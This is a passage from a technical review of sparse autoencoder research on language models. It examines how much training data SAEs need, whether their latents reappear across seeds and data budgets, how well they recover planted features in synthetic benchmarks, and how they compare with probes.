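The constant ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tested buffer sizes were a factor of two apart, as were the widths. With 16K latents, a buffer of 10 million activations was too small and 20 million was enough, so the threshold could be anywhere in between. With 128K latents, it could be anywhere from 80 to 160 million. An eightfold increase in width therefore multiplied the requirement by between 4 and 16. Extrapolating those two extremes to a billion latents gives a requirement between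 about 30 billion and 24 trillion activations.

The ratio also depends on the definition of saturation. Koriagin and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for squared reconstruction error, which is EV on a different scale. They counted a buffer as sufficient if its error exceeded the best value by no more than 5% of the observed range. By that rule, the SAEs with 16K, 32K and 64K latents all needed 80 million activations at a budget of 640 million, so the requirement did not grow with width.

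The fitted law gives a different estimate because its data term does not depend on the dictionary's width. With fresh data, the term drops below 0.005 at about 12 billion activations for a dictionary of any size. For a billion latents, that is a hundredth of the estimate from the constant ratio. Replay would be almost useless, because $R^*$ would be only about 0.07. Each latent would fire on about 380 training tokens on average, compared with about 39,000 at 1,220 activations per latent. The law was least accurate for wide dictionaries with too little training, so there is little reason to trust this extrapolation.

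The number of different activations needed could also depend on the training method. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that BeFOND, the method for learning rare features described earlier, matched Gemma Scope SAEs in sparse probing on Gemma 2 2B. BeFOND used about 524,000 latents and about 6 million training tokens, or 11 per latent, while the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens. But SAEs may need little data to score well on this test whatever the training method, since probing scores also hardly changed with buffer size in the replay experiment.

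### What the plateau misses

These estimates don't show how many activations an SAE needs to learn rare concepts, because rare concepts barely affect EV. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens accounts for about a hundred-millionth of EV on average, so an SAE would have to fail completely on about 500,000 such concepts for its EV to fall by 0.005.

A small buffer may also contain no examples of such a concept, and replay cannot add any. If tokens are independent, the probability of this is 82% for a buffer of 20 million activations and 20% for one of 160 million, while 1.28 billion fresh activations would almost certainly include an example. The concept appears in training about 13 times on average under all three schedules. With the smallest buffer, however, it usually never appears, and when it does, the SAE is often trained on the same occurrence 64 times. A latent trained that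 way might fit one sentence and fail to fire on others about the same concept.

This probably does little harm to the dictionaries in the experiment. A buffer of 160 million activations contains about 1,220 mentions of a concept at the frequency rule's threshold for 128K latents, and much rarer concepts would probably not get a latent even with fresh data.

The risk is greater for dictionaries with millions of latents, which researchers train partly to find rare concepts. If the constant ratio held, a saturated buffer would still contain about 1,220 mentions of a concept at the dictionary's threshold. If the fitted law held, then with a billion latents, EV could level off when such a concept had appeared only about 12 times. The replay experiment did not test whether replay loses rare concepts. To find out, researchers would have to train wide SAEs with and without replay and compare their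 coverage of concepts of known frequency.

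## How much data makes the same latents reappear

Two SAEs can have the same EV but contain different latents, so Ghosh and colleagues compared small-data SAEs with a reference SAE on both benchmark scores and individual latents. With a small fraction of the data, the SAEs scored close to the reference, but most of their latents did not closely match the reference's.

### Similar scores, different latents

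Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They used four designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK) with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The reference SAEs had a budget of 500 million activations from FineWeb. For the smaller budgets, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each refill of the buffer, for a total of 5, 25 or 50 million.

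The team matched the latents in each small-data SAE one-to-one with those in its reference SAE. A latent has a consistent partner if the encoder and decoder pairings match it to the same reference latent. It is strictly matched if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7, which means the directions are less than about 46 degrees apart.

For Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of result look like this. The score columns give the average difference from the 500-million reference across the SAEs of each type:

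| SAE type | Activations | Loss recovered | One-latent probing accuracy | Consistent partner | Strictly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | −0.007 | +0.022 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | −0.002 | +0.036 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | −0.002 | +0.006 | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | −0.005 | −0.018 | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | −0.002 | −0.016 | 83.1% | 41.1% |
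| ReLU | 50 million | −0.002 | −0.004 | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The BatchTopK SAEs scored slightly better on probing when trained on less data, but none of those differences is statistically significant. When trained on 5 million activations, they recovered nearly as much of Gemma's predictive ability as the reference SAE did, but shared only about one latent in 45 with it.

As with GPT-4, loss recovered makes the SAEs look better than they are. In one BatchTopK setting, the score was 0.979 with 5 million activations and 0.987 with 500 million. The unrecovered loss was therefore about 60% larger with 5 million activations than with 500 million (0.021 against 0.013), and about 15% larger with 25 and 50 million.

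The share of strict matches also rose with data in the other two language models. At 50 million activations, it reached 18% for BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B and 15% on Pythia-160M, and about 30% for ReLU on both. The share depends heavily on the cosine cutoff. With BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B, 73% of latents matched at 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. But the share rose with data at every cutoff.

### What a match looks like

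Ghosh and colleagues took the matching rule from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026). When Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs, the pairs fell into two groups, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 where the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 where they didn't. Paulo and Belrose chose a conservative cutoff of 0.7 for both directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same rule.

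Three pairs from the ReLU SAEs for Gemma show why agreement on a partner is not enough. In all three, the encoder and decoder pairings agree:

| Average cosine | Latent in the 5-million SAE | Partner in the 500-million SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions | mathematical formatting, LaTeX code and subscripts |
| 0.4–0.6 | medical words, especially about cancer and research | mathematical expressions, code and formatting symbols |
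| 0.8–1.0 | comparative adjectives and adverbs, often before "than" | comparative adjectives and adverbs, often before "than" |

Only the latents in the last pair respond to the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues picked one pair from each range as an illustration, so the table can't show how often two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.5 share a meaning.

Latent 2,782 in one SAE is paired with latent 2,782 in the other, and 1,507 with 1,507. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so two SAEs with unrelated starting weights would give a matched pair the same number less than once in 16,000 times. Ghosh and colleagues probably started both SAEs from the same random weights, although they don't say so. This would explain how latent 2,782 could have a consistent partner that it barely resembles. Both versions may have begun as the same random direction and drifted apart, but stayed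 closer to each other than to any other latent.

### When more data should lead to the same dictionary

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data learns the same latents as one trained on all of it. As the total amount of data grows without limit, the directions in the two SAEs become identical, apart from their order, if four conditions hold:

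- Both runs use the same design, preprocessing and loss, and sample the same distribution of activations.
- With enough data, the average loss on the sample is close to the average over the whole distribution, for every possible setting of the SAE's weights.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- All SAEs with the lowest possible loss have the same latents apart from their order, and any SAE with clearly different latents has a clearly higher loss.

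The last condition is called identifiability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as the requirement that independent training runs on infinite data give approximately the same dictionary, ignoring the order and sign of its directions.

Random sampling makes the first two conditions plausible. Identifiability is harder to defend because several dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle and an SAE covers them with three latents, 120 degrees apart. Turning all three latents by 60 degrees leaves the loss unchanged, but each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, so none of the three would match under the 0.7 rule. More data would describe the circle more precisely, but both positions would still give the same loss.

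Rare concepts probably also create near-ties. If a dictionary has one latent to spare and two unrelated concepts each occur once per million tokens, giving the latent to either concept lowers the loss by about the same amount. One choice may be slightly better on infinite data, but the difference is too small to affect training much.

Even if all four conditions held, the theorem would give no estimate of how many activations are enough in practice. It keeps the fraction of the dataset fixed while the total grows without limit, so even a 1% subset grows without limit.

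### Changing only the random seed

A direct test of identifiability is to train an SAE twice on the same data from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose did this with TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents by the strict rule. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%.

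Training SAEs with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no match however many SAEs the researchers trained.

Overlap between seeds rose with the number of training tokens and fell with dictionary width and the number of latents active on each token. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss function's many local optima, where training can settle. If they are right, the theorem's third condition fails too, since training doesn't reliably find the lowest loss. We can't tell from disagreement between seeds alone whether the runs reached different but equally good solutions or got stuck in solutions of unequal quality.

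The design of the SAE also matters. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This fits the higher match rates for ReLU in the data-reduction study and the finding by Leask and colleagues that 94% of latents in GPT-2 SAEs had a counterpart in another SAE of the same width.

### Where the unstable latents lie

A latent that fails to reappear in a second SAE might be noise, or the second SAE might represent the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these explanations by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on the same 1 billion activations in the same order.

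For each latent in one SAE, the team counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). This test is easier to pass than the strict rule because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents match the same one. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

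As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens, far beyond the token counts at which EV levelled off in the replay experiment.

An SAE can reconstruct well and still have unstable latents. In TopK SAEs, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902, but the share of unstable latents also rose, from 5.3% to 11.8%. A ReLU SAE with 62 active latents had a lower explained variance, 0.833, but only 0.3% of its latents were unstable.

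The unstable latents fired about 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The written explanations of unstable latents referred more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Switching off unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

Unstable latents from different seeds still seem to lie in much the same subspace, though their individual directions within it differ. In each SAE, they filled a space with an effective dimension of about 59 to 65% of GPT-2's full activation space, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of that smaller space in one SAE also described the unstable latents of another SAE well.

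Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data. They built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true features poorly, even though the SAEs recovered the plane. Neither rarity nor a lack of data caused the failure here. The team doesn't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

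An unstable latent with little effect on average reconstruction can still matter to someone looking for a rare concept, since even a perfect latent for that concept would barely affect the average. This experiment also didn't reach such rare concepts. Even the unstable latents fired about once in 550 tokens on average, while the concepts at the threshold of Anthropic's 1M SAE occur about once in a million tokens.

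### What the small-data match rates can show

Two SAEs trained on the full data can learn different latents, so an SAE trained on less data should not be expected to match all of the reference's latents. The right baseline for Ghosh and colleagues would be a second SAE trained on 500 million activations with a different seed. They describe no such run, so we don't know how close the 28.9% for Gemma and BatchTopK is to the highest match rate we could expect.

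The closest published figures come from Pythia-160M. Ghosh's BatchTopK SAEs, trained on 50 million activations, matched 15% of the latents in their reference SAE, while Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, trained from different seeds, shared 42%. Their SAEs had a different width, covered a different part of the layer, and had 16 times as much training as Ghosh's reference. Since overlap rises with training, the highest overlap to expect at 500 million activations could be below 42%. If Ghosh's SAEs shared their starting weights, their match rates may be higher than independent runs would give.

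Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped another team match latents between layers. Other researchers proposed archetypal SAEs to make dictionaries more stable, but *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes their reported stability to a shared starting point.

It is also unclear how long the small-data SAEs trained. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps the same at every budget and used each retained activation once, but they list a batch size of 2,048 for all configurations. At that size, one pass over 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps, while one pass over 5 million takes only about 2,400. The first two statements could both be true if the smallest runs used batches of about 20 activations, but that would contradict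 the listed batch size.

The ReLU runs raise the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps, so a run that stopped after 2,400 would end with the penalty at about half strength. Among the reference SAEs with 16,000 latents, halving the penalty from 0.06 to 0.03 raised the number of active latents from 84 to 271. The 5-million SAE with a penalty of 0.06 had 83 active latents, so its penalty had probably reached full strength. Either this SAE trained for more steps than using each training example once allows at the listed batch size, or the team shortened the schedule.

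If the smaller budgets did mean fewer updates, the rise from 2.2% to 28.9% combines the effects of more varied data and longer training. The replay experiment showed that these affect EV separately. Paulo and Belrose lengthened training by using more tokens, so their results can't separate the two effects for latents. Researchers could separate them by training on the same 5 million activations for 244,000 steps and counting the matches again.

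### Choosing activations for variety

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether choosing activations better could make up for having few of them. They replaced random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This covers more of activation space, but the sample no longer reflects how often activations fall in each region.

The method tended to select long activation vectors. For Gemma, the selected activations were on average 29% longer than normal at 5 million and 19% longer at 50 million, while random sampling left the average length unchanged. Long vectors are farther apart than short ones at the same angle. For example, two vectors at right angles are about 14 apart if each has length 10, and about 18 apart if each has length 13.

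Farthest-point sampling gave worse reconstruction than random sampling. On Gemma, it lowered loss recovered by 0.020 to 0.023 at 5 million activations and by 0.005 to 0.007 at 50 million. But it gave the higher automated interpretability score in 79% of comparisons across all models, designs and budgets.

Some of that gain may come from sparsity. On Gemma, BatchTopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents and a target of 80 active ones used only 51 to 58 on ordinary text after training on the diverse samples. This is probably because training on longer vectors set the firing threshold too high for ordinary ones. Sparser SAEs in the same study also scored higher on interpretability without any change in sampling. Among the ReLU reference SAEs with 16,000 latents, the score rose from 0.71 with about 1,290 active latents to 0.85 with 84.

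A higher interpretability score also doesn't show that an SAE has recovered more of the language model's features. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, warn that high average scores don't guarantee this and recommend comparisons with randomized models. Gerasimov and colleagues made such a comparison. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still score well, but few of their latents reappeared across seeds.

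Farthest-point sampling might still help with rare concepts if their activations lie far from those of common ones. Ghosh and colleagues evaluated it with SAEBench, which mostly tests common attributes, so their results can't show whether it helps with rare ones.

### Making runs agree without more data

Changes to training can make dictionaries from different seeds agree more without more training data. Brzozowski and Chung constrain each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have a dot product of exactly 1, which limits how far the two can diverge. On Gemma 2 2B, with 50 million training tokens, this made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best active latents for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent between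 seeds than the average of six ordinary SAE designs.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one and far fewer unstable latents. This method requires several training runs and may lose rare concepts. A latent found in only one run in ten would be among the first dropped, even if it represents a real concept.

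### What this means for concept coverage

A latent that responds to a concept is evidence that its SAE covers that concept, but another SAE trained on the same text may not. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicts its activity well. The latent matched to it in a second SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responds to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single training run is likely to miss some interpretable latents.

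Feature splitting can lower the match rate between two SAEs without an equal loss of coverage. If one SAE has a single latent for London and another has several for its boroughs, few of these latents would match one-to-one, but both SAEs would still cover something about London.

The seed results also fit two explanations of the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet. At the rule's threshold, a concept has about a 50% chance of having its own latent. One explanation is that chance in training decides which concepts get one. If so, and if runs are independent, five SAEs would together cover about 97% of the concepts at the threshold, but only about 3% would have a latent in all five. The other is that the language model represents half of those concepts in a way that an SAE can't isolate. All five SAEs would then cover the same half, and more runs wouldn't help. Templeton and colleagues tested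 one SAE at each width, so their curves fit both explanations. Repeating the coverage test on SAEs that differ only in their seed would distinguish the two, and would show whether a researcher looking for a rare concept should train one wide SAE or several narrower ones.

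## Tests against known features and simpler methods

A latent that reappears in every training run may still not match anything the language model uses. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model, but they can build artificial activations from features they choose and see which ones an SAE recovers. They can also compare SAEs with random dictionaries, or with simpler methods on practical tasks.

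### Features planted in artificial data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions, each multiplied by a random strength. The team trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, so the width and sparsity of every SAE matched the data.

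In one version of the test, every feature occurs in 0.625% of samples. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, while the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of them, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A narrow dictionary can't explain this failure, and neither can the rarity of some features, since all were equally common.

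In the other version, the most common features occur in about one in 16 samples and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Explained variance can stay high even when an SAE misses many rare features, because common features account for most of the activity. With the frequencies in the set-up, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. An SAE could miss the other 57% of features and lose only about 1% of the activity.

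Under the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with 3,200 latents would recover features that occur at least once in about 3,200 samples, which is about 54% of the features here. If the TopK SAE recovered the most common 43%, its threshold was about one in 1,100 samples. On the same assumption, the threshold for the other three SAEs was about one in 35. The rule comes from ReLU SAEs on a real model, so it may not hold here, but the comparison suggests that coverage can depend as much on the type of SAE as on its width.

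This test also has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features together produce a reading of about 0.45 on the direction of an inactive one. By chance, about 40 inactive features then look as strong as a typical active feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, even 160 active features in random directions would produce a reading of only about 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data should be harder still because its features are correlated, but it may be easier in this respect.

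The paper does not give the number of synthetic samples, so the experiment can't show whether more data would have recovered the rarer features. In a million samples, the rarest feature would have appeared about three times.

### Latents that exist but fire imprecisely

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features' frequencies follow a power law. Two-thirds of the features form trees, in which a specific feature can occur only when its more general parent does. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million samples. It deliberately has fewer latents than there are features, as SAEs for language models probably do.

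Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored how accurately each latent detects the feature it matches best. The best SAEs, which used Matryoshka training, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes used 2 million samples for training and testing, a hundredth of what the SAEs trained on, but unlike the SAEs, they were trained on labels showing which features were present.

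The SAE score covers only features that some latent already matches, so missing concepts do not explain this gap. Even the rarest features occur about once in 2,000 samples, or 100,000 times during training, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain it either. Allowing more active latents made the latents miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often, and no setting removed the problem.

The benchmark also shows that reconstruction can improve while recovery gets worse. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their active latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well. The SAEs seem to have used accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

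In another experiment, the researchers lowered all the firing frequencies together, which left the ranking of SAE types broadly unchanged. But this does not test whether SAEs miss the rarer features, and the researchers varied the amount of training data only to adjust it for the number of dimensions. The 128-feature experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite comes closer. It also tested Group Bias Adaptation, a training method that aims for latents with a chosen range of firing frequencies. The method recovered all the planted features when that range covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% when it did not. With so few features, the experiment gives little idea of what happens in a dictionary with millions of latents.

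### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether standard scores can distinguish a learned dictionary from a partly random one. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with 500 million tokens each, then trained three restricted versions on the same data:

- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Frozen encoder*: each latent responds to a random direction, and only its threshold and the decoder learn.
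- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma. For causal editing, researchers change latents to make the model, for example, treat Paris as a city in Japan, then check whether it still associates Paris with French.

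| Version | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across all their settings, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

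The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction, such as a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 would reflect a great deal of learning. The encoder in this version can learn freely.

The frozen encoder is a better control for one-latent probing because training can't change what each latent responds to. It scores 0.638, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for probing single dimensions of the same layer without an SAE. Full training adds only about 0.08 to the frozen encoder's score, little more than twice the smallest difference that comparing two single runs can reliably detect, so the test has very little room to detect the effect of more training data.

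The study also shows that explained variance can level off before the latents have moved far from their random starting points. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training (about 25 million tokens) and ended at 0.86. At the 5% point, most decoder directions were still close to where they began. A plateau in explained variance therefore doesn't show that even the common latents have finished learning.

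Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the difference in performance on each test.

### What SAEBench found about width and training length

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types for SAEBench, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, and their latents scored higher on automated interpretability. But the wider SAEs did worse on feature absorption, though only slightly worse in the case of Matryoshka SAEs.

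Most types of SAE also did worse on spurious correlation removal (SCR) as they got wider. This test works like the earlier experiment with professors and nurses, but researchers switch off a fixed number of latents linked to gender. If a wide SAE has split gender into many latents, much of the gender information remains after 20 of them are switched off. However, the decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents they switched off. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on this test as they got wider.

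Training length may have contributed to these results. SAEs of every width were trained on about 500 million tokens, so the narrowest had about 122,000 tokens per latent and the widest about 7,600. More data might have helped the widest SAEs on some tests, though probably not on absorption, because absorption lowers the training loss.

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs with 16,000 latents at several points in training, between 0 and 500 million tokens. Many scores made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. They warn that small gains in a score can reflect large improvements in the latents, and that longer training may be worthwhile, especially for wide dictionaries. Their tests also cover mostly common concepts, which an SAE should learn early.

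Chanin later found that SCR is a poor measure of quality. He trained four SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them throughout training. When he switched off 500 latents, the SCR score fell as training went on, which would imply that less training makes a better SAE. With ten latents, it fell for two of the four SAEs. Scores on a related SAEBench test, targeted probe perturbation, also fell during training with 500 latents switched off. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs. The evidence that width harms SAEs therefore comes mainly from absorption, which he did not audit.

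Matryoshka training requires the first latents in the list to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so a "mammal" latent near the start must fire on pigs even if there is a "pig" latent further down. This approach has some independent support. On SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, even though they reconstructed activations poorly.

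Matryoshka's advantage seems to depend on the details of training. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, using different training settings and a different measure of recovery, Matryoshka had the lowest recovery and TopK the highest. In their own synthetic data, Matryoshka training shifted recovery slightly towards moderately common features, but it missed some of the most common ones and did not recover the rare ones.

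### A few very large activations

Reconstruction scores can also be misleading when one direction dominates the activations. Language models produce "massive activations", extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first token. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these values concentrated between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component, in the middle layers of ten models.

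SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lies in the rest of the activation. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside it} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1 - w}$$

In GPT-2, $w$ is about 0.97, so an SAE that leaves 14% of the remaining variance unexplained still has an explained variance of about 99.6%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs with an explained variance of 99.96% left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, for about 16 passes, so more varied data might have reduced the error, though the formula would still apply.

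At a layer like this, explained variance is an even weaker sign of coverage than usual. If the GPT-2 SAE went from explaining 86% of the remaining variance to 90%, its reported score would rise by only about 0.001. A researcher who stopped adding data when the score changed by less than 0.005 would stop far too early.

A dominant direction probably did not inflate the scores in the replay experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Delisle and Tan found that one direction holds 97% of the variance in that model, but only 3% when they left out the first token. The replay SAEs never explained more than 72% of the variance at the main layer. If the dominant direction had been in the data and the SAEs had reconstructed it well, their scores would have been above 97%. Other published scores may be more affected. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance outside the main direction is about 2.1 times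 the reported share. In some other released dictionaries, normalization greatly reduces the effect.

Massive activations also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. A TopK SAE can build the dominant direction from many different sets of latents, and different runs learn different sets. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when each one was switched off. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

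Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappear across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so most seed dependence has other causes.

Squared error causes a similar problem whenever some directions are much larger than others. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, planted 16 features in eight dimensions and stretched the space so that the largest scale factor was 100 times the smallest. SAEs trained on the stretched data had a recovery score of 0.50. Undoing the stretching before training raised the score to 0.84, with the same information and number of samples.

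### Ordinary probes and direct steering

A researcher who already has labelled examples of a concept can train a probe on the whole activation without using an SAE. This is a stronger baseline than the single dimensions OpenAI's team used in its 61 probing tasks on GPT-4. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with ordinary probes, including in conditions that might favour SAEs, such as scarce or noisy labels and test data that differ from the training data. SAEs did worse than logistic regression probes, according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's summary of the result.

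Some studies favour SAEs, but their results can depend on which simpler method is used for comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe positive results on Gemma from comparisons of SAE classifiers only with the activation at the last token. When Kantamneni's team added ordinary probes that combine information from all the tokens in a text, much of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results in March 2025, including on detecting harmful intent, and gave SAE research a lower priority. A missing latent could explain such a failure, as with the Pile SAE that lacked a latent for harmful requests. But the synthetic results show that a probe can outperform an SAE even when the SAE has the right latent, because the latent misses some cases and fires wrongly on others. A low detection score could have either cause, so it doesn't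 measure coverage by itself.

When an SAE performs poorly at steering a model toward a very common concept, it is less likely that the SAE failed to learn the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark that tests steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. A simple method, which adds the average difference between activations for different languages to the model's activation, scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance. The same approach with SAE latents scored 42.3. Text in different languages is plentiful, so the SAE had many examples to learn from. However, the two methods acted on different layers, and Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the gap may not come from the SAE itself.

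### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Probes need labels, so researchers can only use them to find concepts they have already thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an SAE's dictionary can help researchers discover concepts they had not specified in advance, even if a probe does better on a fixed task. The base64 latents in the one-layer study are an early example of such discoveries, and OpenAI's study of malicious behaviour in GPT-4o after fine-tuning is a later one.

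A latent can help researchers discover a concept without being very accurate. If it fires on only half of the relevant passages, a researcher can still notice the concept, collect labelled examples and train a probe to detect it reliably. But if the dictionary has no latent for the concept, the researcher may never know to look for it. Coverage of rare concepts therefore matters most for discovery, where probes cannot replace SAEs, and the planted-feature tests suggest that SAEs with good reconstruction scores can still miss most of them.
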